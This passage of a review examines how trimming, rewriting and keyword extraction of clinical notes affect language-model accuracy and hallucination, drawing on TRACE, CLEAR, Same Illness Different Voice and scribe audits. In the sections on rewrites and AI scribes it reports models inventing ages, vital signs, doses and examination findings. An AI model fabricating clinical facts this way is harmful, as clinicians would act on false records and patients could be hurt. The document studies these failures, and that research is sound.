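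A second step looks for repetition without using the log. TRACE splits the notes into sentences and paragraphs and counts how often each one occurs. It treats text that occurs in more than five patients' records as a template and deletes every instance. If text occurs more than once in one patient's record, TRACE treats it as copied and keeps only the first instance.

To check the deletions, two physicians reviewed 150 passages from each step, mixed with random passages, without knowing which were which. They judged that 0.3% to 6.6% of the characters TRACE had identified as template text were the note author's own words, compared with 15% to 24% in the random passages. Annotators also marked the template text in the 100 notes these passages came from, and TRACE found 86% of it.

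These checks did not cover copied text, which made up more than three quarters of what TRACE flagged and had no reliable answer key. Mistakes there should matter less because one copy stays in the record, but that copy may be years old. If a doctor copies "takes warfarin" forward at every visit, keeping only the mention from 2019 removes a sign that the patient still takes it.

Deleting templates carries a different risk, because a sentence repeated across many records can still report a real finding. Many doctors write "lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally without wheezes, rales or rhonchi" after a normal examination. The sentence would easily occur in more than five records, and TRACE would then delete it from all of them, removing the finding that each patient's lungs were clear. Cahoon and colleagues acknowledge that the program may remove repeated findings that are clinically relevant.

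### What TRACE did to accuracy

The headline result is that TRACE removed 47.3% of the text in the records of 1,000 randomly chosen patients, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. The average cut per patient was smaller, 38.9%, because the longest records lost the largest shares. The researchers did not test accuracy on this sample. They tested it on four other groups of patients, whose notes shrank by 12% to 31%:

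| Patients | Text removed | Task | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 liver transplant patients | 24% | Extracting 13 conditions | +0.004 |
| 100 deliveries | 31% | Extracting seven facts about pregnancy and birth | −0.009 |
| 279 liver transplant patients | 24% | Predicting five-year survival | −0.011 |
| 42,130 deliveries | 31% | Predicting heavy bleeding after birth | +0.018 |
| 50,000 Stanford hospital stays | 30% | Predicting readmission within 30 days | −0.002 |
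| 45,135 Boston hospital stays | 12% | Predicting readmission within 30 days | +0.007 |

The cut was smallest in the Boston data, which did not include Epic's log, so TRACE could use only its second step.

Cahoon and colleagues conclude that trimming did not reduce performance by 0.05 or more, the loss they counted as meaningful. They chose that margin after seeing the first results, which would normally be a reason for doubt, but it hardly matters for extraction because the 95% confidence intervals rule out average losses larger than about 0.005 for the transplant patients and 0.023 for the deliveries. Deleting random passages of the same total length gave worse results than TRACE, so the choice of text made a difference.

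TRACE's 47% cut in record length and its finding of no lost accuracy come from different patients, so they don't show that it can shorten records that much without losing accuracy. Within each tested group, though, accuracy was not consistently lower for the patients whose records shrank the most, which offers some indirect reassurance.

The prediction results are weaker evidence about language models than they appear in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, did the extraction and predicted survival, but a conventional classifier predicted bleeding and readmission, using a list of numbers that software produced from the latest 32,000 tokens of each record.

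The survival test is also weak evidence about what trimming removes, because even with the original notes the model scored only slightly higher than a program that flagged every patient would. The model had to flag an outcome that occurred in 19% of patients. It scored 0.36 with the original notes and 0.35 with the trimmed ones, while flagging every patient would score 0.32.

F1 can hide a change in the kind of error a classifier makes. In the bleeding test, F1 rose with TRACE because the classifier raised fewer false alarms, but recall fell from 59% to 53%, so it missed about six more of every 100 heavy bleeds. The opposite happened for readmission at Stanford, where recall rose from 63% to 68% and precision fell from 52% to 48%. The classifier's ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, so a hospital that noticed such a shift could correct it by moving the cut-off for raising an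 alarm.

The study does not count invented values separately. The extraction prompts required an answer from a fixed set for each item, so Gemini could not make up a story about the patient, but it could still report a condition the patient did not have. The closest measure of invention is therefore specificity, the share of absent findings that a model correctly leaves out, which did not change significantly with TRACE. The odds of a correct answer on absent findings were the same with and without TRACE for the transplant patients, and 9% lower with TRACE for the deliveries, with a plausible range from 23% lower to 8% higher.

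### Cheaper, but not more accurate

Cutting much of the record saved money and left measured accuracy about the same. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that, at September 2026 prices, Stanford would save between $1.00 million and $13.58 million over three years, depending on the model, if staff asked one question per patient visit. Running TRACE on the sample of 1,000 patients cost $4.47. The estimate assumes that the model would otherwise receive the patient's entire record with every question, so a hospital that already searches or summarises the record first would save less.

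This is a good reason to remove duplicates, but it isn't evidence that doing so prevents errors. Cahoon and colleagues suggest that note bloat dilutes the important information in a record. If that dilution misled the model, removing the bloat should have raised the scores, but on average it didn't. This result agrees with the padding experiment on 300 hospital records, in which adding templates or copied text did little harm.

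TRACE also isn't designed to remove the stray remarks that misled models in the distractor experiments, because it looks for repetition and such remarks usually occur only once. The remark about the sister's greyhound would remain after both steps. Even if somebody had copied it into a later note, TRACE would keep the first copy.

### Giving the model only part of the note

Keeping only selected sections is a cruder method, because it discards text that appears nowhere else. *A Comparative Investigation of Zero-shot Prompting and Fine-tuning for Clinical Note Summarization* tested models that summarise clinical notes on full inputs and on truncated inputs, which were about half as long on average. Truncation reduced performance by less than 2% in models fine-tuned for the task and barely changed it in models given only instructions.

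Half of the input therefore added almost nothing to the score, but the score is a rough measure. It averages eight automatic metrics, several of which count words or phrases shared with a clinician's summary. One of them, AlignScore, is meant to check factual consistency, but averaging could hide a change in it. A summary that left out the bleeding ulcer could be dangerous, yet it would lose only a few matching words.

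Models that work from instructions alone also scored poorly with either input. The best of them reached 0.21, compared with 0.307 for the best trained model. If a model's summary already matches the clinician's poorly with the full note, removing half of the note may not lower its score much.

Which sections to include also depends on the question. In the study by Hager and colleagues, for example, adding laboratory results to the history helped most with diagnosing pancreatitis, while adding scans helped most with diagnosing an inflamed gallbladder.

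### Passages around the relevant terms

Retrieval selects which parts of a note to keep for each question. *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction* (Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CLEAR, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name that adds wrong answer options to exam questions.

Suppose the question is whether a patient is homeless. A language model lists all the clinical terms in the notes, and further steps keep those related to homelessness. The software then adds synonyms from a medical dictionary and from GPT-4. It searches the note for every remaining or added term and keeps the 150 words before and after each match. Another model reads only these passages and answers that homelessness is present, absent or uncertain.

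The researchers compared this with two alternatives on 13 conditions and social circumstances in the notes of patients treated for opioid addiction. The first gave the model the full note. The second split the note into pieces and used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to find the five pieces most similar to the question.

| | Passages around terms | Most similar pieces | Full note |
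|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1, six models | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| F1, GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| F1, Flan-T5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average tokens read per note | 1,100 | 3,800 | 6,100 |

This is the clearest case in which deleting most of a note improved accuracy. The full-note average partly reflects the limits of older models, some of which could read only a small piece at a time. But GPT-4 could read a whole note at once and still did better with the selected passages.

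Shorter text may explain part of the gain over the full note, because it distracts the model less, but it can't alone explain the gain over the most similar pieces. In a test with the model Mixtral, Lopez and colleagues widened the passages to 185 words on each side and shrank the competing pieces, so that their method now used more text than the competing one. Their method's F1 rose by 0.01, while the competing method's fell by 0.02. The competing method's main weakness seems to have been ranking, as it often placed the most useful piece low on its list.

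The method depends heavily on the list of terms. When the researchers took terms only from the dictionary and GPT-4, and not from the notes themselves, GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.86 overall and by 0.40 for substance use disorder. Doctors evidently described that condition in words that neither source had supplied, so the model never received those passages. A model given the full note could still pick up unexpected wording.

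How the researchers chose their test notes may also have favoured the method. To get enough positive cases, they selected notes that contained certain search terms or belonged to patients with a relevant diagnosis code. A search for terms is most likely to fail on notes that describe a condition only in unusual words, and such notes would be rarer in this sample than in a hospital's files.

The researchers measured false "present" answers (as specificity) and missed conditions (as sensitivity) separately. But their main comparison of the three methods uses F1, which combines both kinds of error, so those averages do not show which kind became rarer. All six models are also old. TRACE, by contrast, left the extraction scores of the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro almost unchanged. This difference could mean that current models need less help with long notes, or equally that selecting passages for one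 question works better than a general clean-up. These two studies do not show which explanation is right, because they used different models and different methods.

In *Predicting treatment retention in medication for opioid use disorder*, other researchers extracted the same 13 variables with this method to predict which patients would stay in treatment. Any mention the search misses would also be missing from the data used for those predictions.

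### Keywords without their sentences

Key-term input cuts the most from a note, since it keeps the terms and drops the sentences around them. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) tested it on the discharge notes of 467 hospital stays for kidney stones. The task was to tell whether a stay had been longer than the median.

Their software links each word in a note to the word that follows it, which produces a network. It ranks words by how often they lie on the shortest paths between other words, then joins neighbouring high-ranking words into phrases. The keywords went to ModernBERT, a classifier that reads text and picks a category but does not write. This table shows its F1 when it could read only a limited number of tokens:

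| Limit | Original note | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.443 | 0.686 |
| 100 tokens | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| 512 tokens | 0.665 | 0.767 |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.690 | 0.743 |

The classifier did better with keywords than with the original notes at every token limit. Miok and colleagues infer that redundant or irrelevant text in the notes hides the useful information, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The notes often ran to more than 6,000 tokens, so at a limit of 512 the classifier received less than a tenth of such a note. The keywords came from the whole note, and they may have worked better because they included facts from text that the limit cut off.

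The gain was smaller at 1,024 tokens than at 512, which fits this explanation, but the results varied enough between test runs that the difference could be chance. ModernBERT can process about 8,000 tokens, so testing it on complete notes would have been a fairer comparison. The task is also easier than a real forecast, because doctors write discharge notes at the end of a stay, when they already know how long it lasted.

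The language model in the study had to explain a patient's long stay from either the full note or the full note with keywords placed in front. It never received the keywords alone. On a five-point scale for clarity and usefulness, another language model rated the explanations 3.86 without keywords and 4.01 with them. Three medical specialists rated ten cases, giving averages of 2.58 without keywords and 3.15 with them.

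Most of the specialists' preference came from one person, whose average rose from 1.55 to 3.00. Another slightly preferred the explanations written without keywords. The specialists read a language model's short bullet-point summaries of the explanations, not the originals. The model was given the keywords for every summary, even when the explanation was supposed to come from the full note alone.

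An explanation can be clear and useful to read but still be wrong. Miok and colleagues write that irrelevant detail makes language models prone to hallucination, but they did not count hallucinations with or without keywords. Their result for language models is also about highlighting. It suggests that pointing out key terms may improve an explanation, but it doesn't show what would happen if the rest of the note were removed.

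Cutting a note to its key terms could introduce errors by removing negations. The keyword software used in *TT-XAI* had a minimum word length of three letters, which would exclude "no". In the swollen-calf note, "no chest pain" would become "chest pain", and a model that accurately reported the shortened note's contents would wrongly include chest pain.

Reducing a note to keywords could also make a distractor more misleading. In the MedDistractQA case of the drowsy man, the words "aunt" and "friend" make the remark about low blood sugar irrelevant. A program that keeps only medical terms would drop both words and keep "low blood sugar", which would then look like a fact about the man.

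### What this means for different tasks

| Task | Effect of trimming | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a set question from a note | Selected passages raised F1 in older models; removing duplicates made little difference in a newer one | Measured only as false positives; removing duplicates did not change their rate significantly |
| Predicting bleeding or readmission | Removing duplicates made little difference to F1 but shifted the balance between misses and false alarms | Does not apply, since the classifier writes nothing |
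| Summarising a hospital stay | Halving the input made little difference to automatic scores | No separate count |
| Diagnosing a patient or advising on urgency | None of these studies tested it | No count |

Keeping only the passages around key terms suits the first task because the question is known in advance. A hospital that wants to know which of its patients are homeless can build a list of terms, check it against a few hundred notes and add any missing phrases. Trimming is worth trying here even with a current model, if only because shorter notes cost less to process.

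Diagnosis is different because nobody knows beforehand which terms matter. A search for passages about calf pain would find the swelling and the flight, but it could easily miss the bleeding ulcer, which matters only once a doctor considers blood thinners. None of these studies compared a language model's answers from key terms alone, the most drastic form of trimming, with its answers from the full note.

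## What is lost or invented when a note is trimmed or rewritten?

Suppose a doctor writes this about a patient who has become short of breath:

> Denies chest pain. Father had an MI at 52. Warfarin stopped two weeks ago. PE considered, CT negative.

An MI is a heart attack, warfarin is a blood thinner, and a PE is a blood clot in the lungs, which the CT scan did not find. Software that keeps only the main medical terms would give a model this instead:

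> chest pain, MI, warfarin, PE

All four terms occur in the note, but each of them now suggests something false about the patient.

| In the note | What the cut removes | Wrong conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Denies chest pain | Negation | The patient has chest pain |
| Father had an MI at 52 | Person | The patient has had a heart attack |
| Warfarin stopped two weeks ago | Time | The patient is taking a blood thinner |
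| PE considered, CT negative | Certainty | The patient has a clot in the lungs |

The four errors also form a believable story about a heart patient who developed a clot despite taking a blood thinner, so little about it would signal an error to either a model or a doctor.

If the model then wrote "previous heart attack", its output would be faithful to its input. A checker that compared the output with the four terms would probably pass it, but one with the full note would call it a hallucination. Measuring hallucination after trimming therefore requires comparing the output with the original note. Wu and colleagues' scoring instructions also count a missing onset, duration or timing as an omission, so the same cut can cause both a hallucination and an omission.

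### Negation and family history in real notes

Models sometimes make these mistakes even when they have the full sentences. De Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, tested five models on the records of 155 cardiology and 174 infectious-disease patients at a Brazilian university hospital. For each patient, the models had to mark 14 items, such as diabetes or fever, as present or absent.

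False positives commonly came from complicated negation. In one example, a patient denies a family history of heart disease but reports that a grandfather had a heart attack. Other false positives came from diagnoses that the doctor mentioned only as possibilities.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true findings a model caught and the share of absent findings it correctly left out. Guessing would score about 0.5.

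| | Qwen-32B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Mixtral-8x7B | LLaMA 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own heart attack | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Family history of coronary disease | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Family history of diabetes, high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol or stroke | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

De Jesus and colleagues describe family history as a difficult item, but the two best models handled it about as well as they handled the patient's own heart attacks. The full sentences evidently contained the information a capable model needed. Reducing them to a list of key terms would remove that information for good and weak models alike.

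Keeping the word "denies" doesn't always lead a model to the right answer, though. One note said the patient denied having diabetes but also recorded long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a blood sugar measure in the diabetic range. Two models followed the denial, while the other three correctly identified diabetes. Here the terms "diabetes" and "metformin" alone would have suggested the right answer, but only by chance.

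The scores are rough because the researchers merged each patient's notes into one text, counted a condition as present if the notes conflicted, and corrected some of their own labels after seeing where the models' answers differed from them.

Models can also miss family history altogether. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, neither of two models extracted a family history of cancer, although the reference data contained it. The study suggests the information may have been scattered across several notes.

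### The same cases in three voices

Restating a note might avoid these losses, because the model writes new sentences that can still state who had the heart attack and when. The main test is *Same Illness, Different Voice*, in which Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell each of 1,000 MedQA cases in a clinician's voice and two patients' voices, one shaped by worries about money and work and the other by family, tradition and bodily metaphor.

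A second model checked whether each retelling kept every original fact and sent back any that did not. Three physicians then reviewed the retellings of 100 cases and found no missing or altered facts.

All 12 open models in the study were less accurate with the patients' voices than with the clinical voice. Mean accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the voice shaped by money worries and 53.1% with the voice shaped by tradition. The pooled drop was 9.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.2 to 11.0. Larger models were more accurate, but their drop was no smaller, at least among models of 3 to 24 billion parameters.

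In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude and forgetful and struggles to find words. The correct diagnosis is Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models answered correctly. In the version shaped by tradition, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Only two models answered that version correctly, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations.

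Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the models read the metaphor as a symptom can't be the whole explanation. In the version shaped by money worries, the man says plainly that he isn't seeing things, and the retelling ends with the entire original exam case. The models still gave exactly the same spread of answers, with two right and eight choosing Lewy body dementia.

### How much of the penalty comes from the voice?

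The patients' versions differed from the clinical ones in more than voice. They averaged 261 and 301 words, against 117 for the clinical version, and only about half gave the patient's age in figures. Most also added a detail that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. The researchers generated them at a higher temperature (0.90 against 0.25), which makes a model's output more random.

Singh and colleagues checked most of these differences. The penalty was about the same for longer and shorter retellings, and it did not grow with the number of relevant additions. It was 8.5 points when both patient versions gave the age in figures, and 6.5 points in the strictest subset, which had 106 questions with the age stated and at most one relevant addition per retelling.

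In 84 of the retellings about money worries, the model that wrote them had accidentally included the original case, word for word, after the patient's story. Accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice, which missing facts can't explain. The extra narrative must have interfered, much as a distractor sentence does.

The researchers could not rule out an effect of temperature, because they never produced a plain retelling at the higher setting. They therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings, not that a patient's way of speaking is the sole cause. The voices are also a model's imitations, which the physicians rated as less realistic than the clinical versions. The study doesn't measure how models treat any real community.

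### Restating against structured extraction

Singh and colleagues then tried several remedies. In one, called restating, each model rewrote the patient's account as a short clinical case and answered from the rewrite without seeing the original. It was told to keep every symptom, denial, number and medication, to drop money worries, emotion and metaphor, and to add nothing. In another, called structured extraction, the model filled in fixed fields, such as age, symptoms present, symptoms absent and medications, and answered from those.

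The table gives mean accuracy over 11 models. It leaves out Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model that could not reliably produce either kind of text.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patients' voices | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reasoning first, with an instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Structured extraction | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
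| Structured extraction plus the original account | 62.6% | 56.1% | 6.5 |
| Restating | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

Restating halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' voices by 3.9 points. It corrected 56.8% of the answers that a model had got right in the clinical voice but wrong in a patient's voice. It also turned 19.8% of the correct answers to patients' accounts into incorrect ones.

After restating, the model received the exam's original question, which many of the patients' accounts had reworded. Part of the gain came from this change in the question. In the 207 cases where both accounts contained the original wording, restating narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the other cases.

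Structured extraction closed the gap between voices as much as restating did, but it did so by lowering accuracy for every voice, most of all the clinical one. Overall, extraction was 7.1 points less accurate than restating, and it was less accurate in all 11 models.

Lost facts probably explain most of that difference. A model audited 100 cases, and no clinician checked the audit. By the model's count, the extracted fields kept 80% of the facts in the clinical version and 73% and 72% of those in the patients' versions, while the rewrites kept 96%, 84% and 81% respectively.

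The result is evidence against this particular form, not structured extraction in general. The form had no field for remedies taken or for exposures, and its instructions were to remove references to home remedies, while the restating instructions were to keep them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a better form might perform better. But whoever designs a form has to decide in advance which facts could matter, while a free-text rewrite can include facts that nobody anticipated.

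The rewrites also lost facts. In the audited sample, restating left a 2.0-point penalty for patients' voices, which disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how many facts each rewrite had kept.

### What the rewrites made up

The rewrites often added information despite the instruction to add nothing. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34% gave an age in numerals that did not appear in the original. A few of these may have harmlessly converted an age written in words, but half of the ages were off by eight years or more.

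The models also invented vital signs, laboratory values and doses. At least one appeared in 29% of rewrites of the accounts about money worries and 19% of rewrites of those shaped by tradition, compared with 8% for the clinical voice. About one in eight of the invented values matched the original exam case, so the models had sometimes memorized the question. They also added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies", which could be dangerous if the patient has an allergy but didn't mention it.

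Models differed widely in how often they invented details when rewriting patients' accounts. Gemma-3-12B did so in 5% of its rewrites and Ministral-8B in 39%, so a clinic could avoid many invented details by choosing its model carefully.

In the audited sample, each medically relevant addition was associated with a one-point lower chance of a correct answer. The rewrites of patients' accounts averaged about three such additions, so if the relationship is causal and the effects add up, the additions lowered accuracy by roughly three points, though restating still helped overall. But an invented blood pressure in a patient's record would remain there for the next doctor to use, even if the advice given at the time was right.

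### People who leave things out

Patients also trim their own stories because they don't know which symptoms matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about everyday illness and randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

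When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming conditions.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message containing only part of the information needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16 conversations, but not in the other nine.

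However, missing information can't account for the whole failure. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. The larger drop came afterwards, when people had to pick from the suggestions. Wording or chance may also have mattered. Two people sent very similar messages about the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

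Bean and colleagues did not vary how much people told the models, so they can't say how many wrong answers came from incomplete descriptions. Two studies with written cases test the effect of missing information more directly. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or medical history, and Llama-3.3-70B's diagnostic accuracy fell. *MediQ* (2024) also reports a pronounced drop in accuracy as models received less of the case. When the models could ask for more information, each asked nothing in most cases.

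Leaving out relevant facts therefore leads to wrong answers in written cases, and very likely does so with real users. The models Bean and colleagues tested in 2024 are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. All three studies measured accuracy and did not count invented content.

### Do models fill the gaps?

A model given an incomplete note might also make up the missing part. The closest thing to direct evidence is the ages that models invented when rewriting patients' accounts as exam-style cases. About half of the accounts gave no age in figures, and the models added one in roughly seven in ten of those, or 34% of all rewrites. Exam-style cases nearly always open with the patient's age, so the models seem to have added one to fit the format.

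Commercial products have done something similar. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Two of them documented a physical examination after telephone consultations, presenting what the patient said as examination findings.

These cases show that models sometimes invent details that a document normally contains but the source lacks. It is reasonable to infer that models would do the same with trimmed notes, but nobody has tested this by removing context from a note and counting the inventions before and after. The slightly higher hallucination rate in short vignettes isn't evidence for it, because those vignettes had the same medical content as the long ones. The risk may be lower when the model only has to answer a narrow question, because the answer requires fewer details.

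A related fault has better evidence. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, tested whether models can tell when they have enough information to decide. They used medical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. When some items are unknown, the case is decidable only if:

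lowest possible total ≥ 2, or highest possible total < 2

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the missing items don't matter. A patient with high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could have one to four points, so the case can't be decided.

The models saw a decidable case and an undecidable one and had to pick the decidable one. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 picked wrongly in 34.2% of pairs. When the researchers added one more relevant fact to the undecidable case without making it decidable, the error rate rose to 52.5%. With maximum reasoning, its error rates were 1.7% and 5.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate still rose with high reasoning, from 12.5% to 23.3%.

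Irrelevant sentences had the opposite effect on models that did not reason first, making a case seem less decidable. A model might therefore treat a note trimmed to its relevant facts as more complete than it is, though the study did not test trimming.

Deleting a "no" from a note can greatly change the same score. Take a 60-year-old with high blood pressure and no heart failure, diabetes or earlier stroke. The total is one, so the risk is not high. If trimming removes the three negative findings entirely, the total could be anything from one to five, and the risk level can no longer be determined. If trimming removes only the negations and keeps the names of the three conditions, the total becomes five.

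### Keeping the original in view

Singh and colleagues recommend that clinicians keep access to the patient's own account and that a rewrite never replace it in the record. A doctor who suspects that a blood pressure reading was invented can then check the original account, but doctors have little reason to suspect this when the rewrite reads smoothly and looks complete.

Checking every statement in a summary would take too long. The clinicians who worked with Chung and colleagues needed about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that pace, checking a summary with 30 statements would take over an hour. A doctor who already knows the patient would be faster, but checking could still use up the time saved by an automatic summary.

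Giving the model the patient's original account along with the extracted fields raised overall accuracy from 53.1% to 58.3%, presumably because it restored lost facts, but it also widened the gap between voices from 4.9 to 6.5 points. Weston and Sukhbaatar had similarly found that a rewrite helped less when the model could still see the unwanted text. It may be best for the model to answer from the rewrite alone and for the clinician to see both the rewrite and the original.

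### Checking that the words occur in the note

Software can do some of the checking. In *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026) plan to use a model to find signs of a connective-tissue disorder in patients' notes. The model must mark the exact words in the note that mention each sign. A simple program then searches the note for those words and discards anything it can't find.

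This reliably catches invented quotations. A similar search could flag most of the made-up values in restated cases, although it would also flag a correct "53" if the patient had said "fifty-three". Neither search can catch the errors in the worked example, because "chest pain", "MI", "warfarin" and "PE" all occur word for word in the note.

Arvan and colleagues therefore add separate steps that label each finding as present, absent or hypothetical, attach a date, and link related findings. The labels must come from a fixed list, which prevents made-up categories but not wrong choices. The researchers intend to count these wrong choices separately. Their paper is a plan, so it has no results yet.

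A summary can also link facts incorrectly. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a model-written summary said that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the record showed that the tube was for a procedure. Even if exact quotations supported both the tube and the shock, the stated reason for the tube would still be false.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often exact quotations support the claims they are attached to. They had 14 models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and attach a quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%.

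Most of the unsupported claims arose because the model quoted too little, not because it invented them. The quotations usually supported part of the claim, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better ones, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. For patients' notes, which the study did not cover, it would be sensible to require the model to quote the whole sentence, so that the quotation includes words like "denies" and "father" as well as the term. That would still fail when the context is in a heading several lines above, such as "Family history".

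### Auditing what was removed

None of these checks detects omissions, which is a serious gap because omissions can be much more common than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations.

Model judges are poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error and had model judges score both versions. When the error was added or altered content, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. They did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs when the error was a missing fact, where chance is 50%. Rewording the instructions did not make the judges useful for detecting omissions.

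The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the best version missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions. It flagged 36.9% of them, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes.

Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences from the notes clinicians would include in a summary. Their system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences for a new patient and flags those that the AI-written summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten flags for each of 25 patients, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per patient as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to rate importance. The new system costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

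This audit learns which facts are important from what clinicians usually write, so it may overlook an unusual fact that matters for one patient. It also removes template text from the notes before checking them. If trimming software had wrongly deleted "lungs clear" as template text, the audit would probably remove the phrase too and miss the loss.

Trimmed notes should be easier to audit than summaries, because the software can list exactly what it deleted. The physicians who checked TRACE's deletions for Cahoon and colleagues judged who had written the deleted text (at most 6.6% was the note author's own), but not whether a doctor would need it. A stronger audit would show clinicians the deleted passages and the question the model had to answer, and ask whether any passage could change the answer.

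The software could also leave a marker wherever it cuts something, such as "family history removed". Fox and colleagues describe a test outside medicine in which such markers helped models detect missing text. They couldn't use markers in their own work because nobody knows in advance where a scribe's note is missing information. Trimming software can mark the gaps because it makes the cuts, and the marker would show the model that a family history exists, even if the model can't read it.
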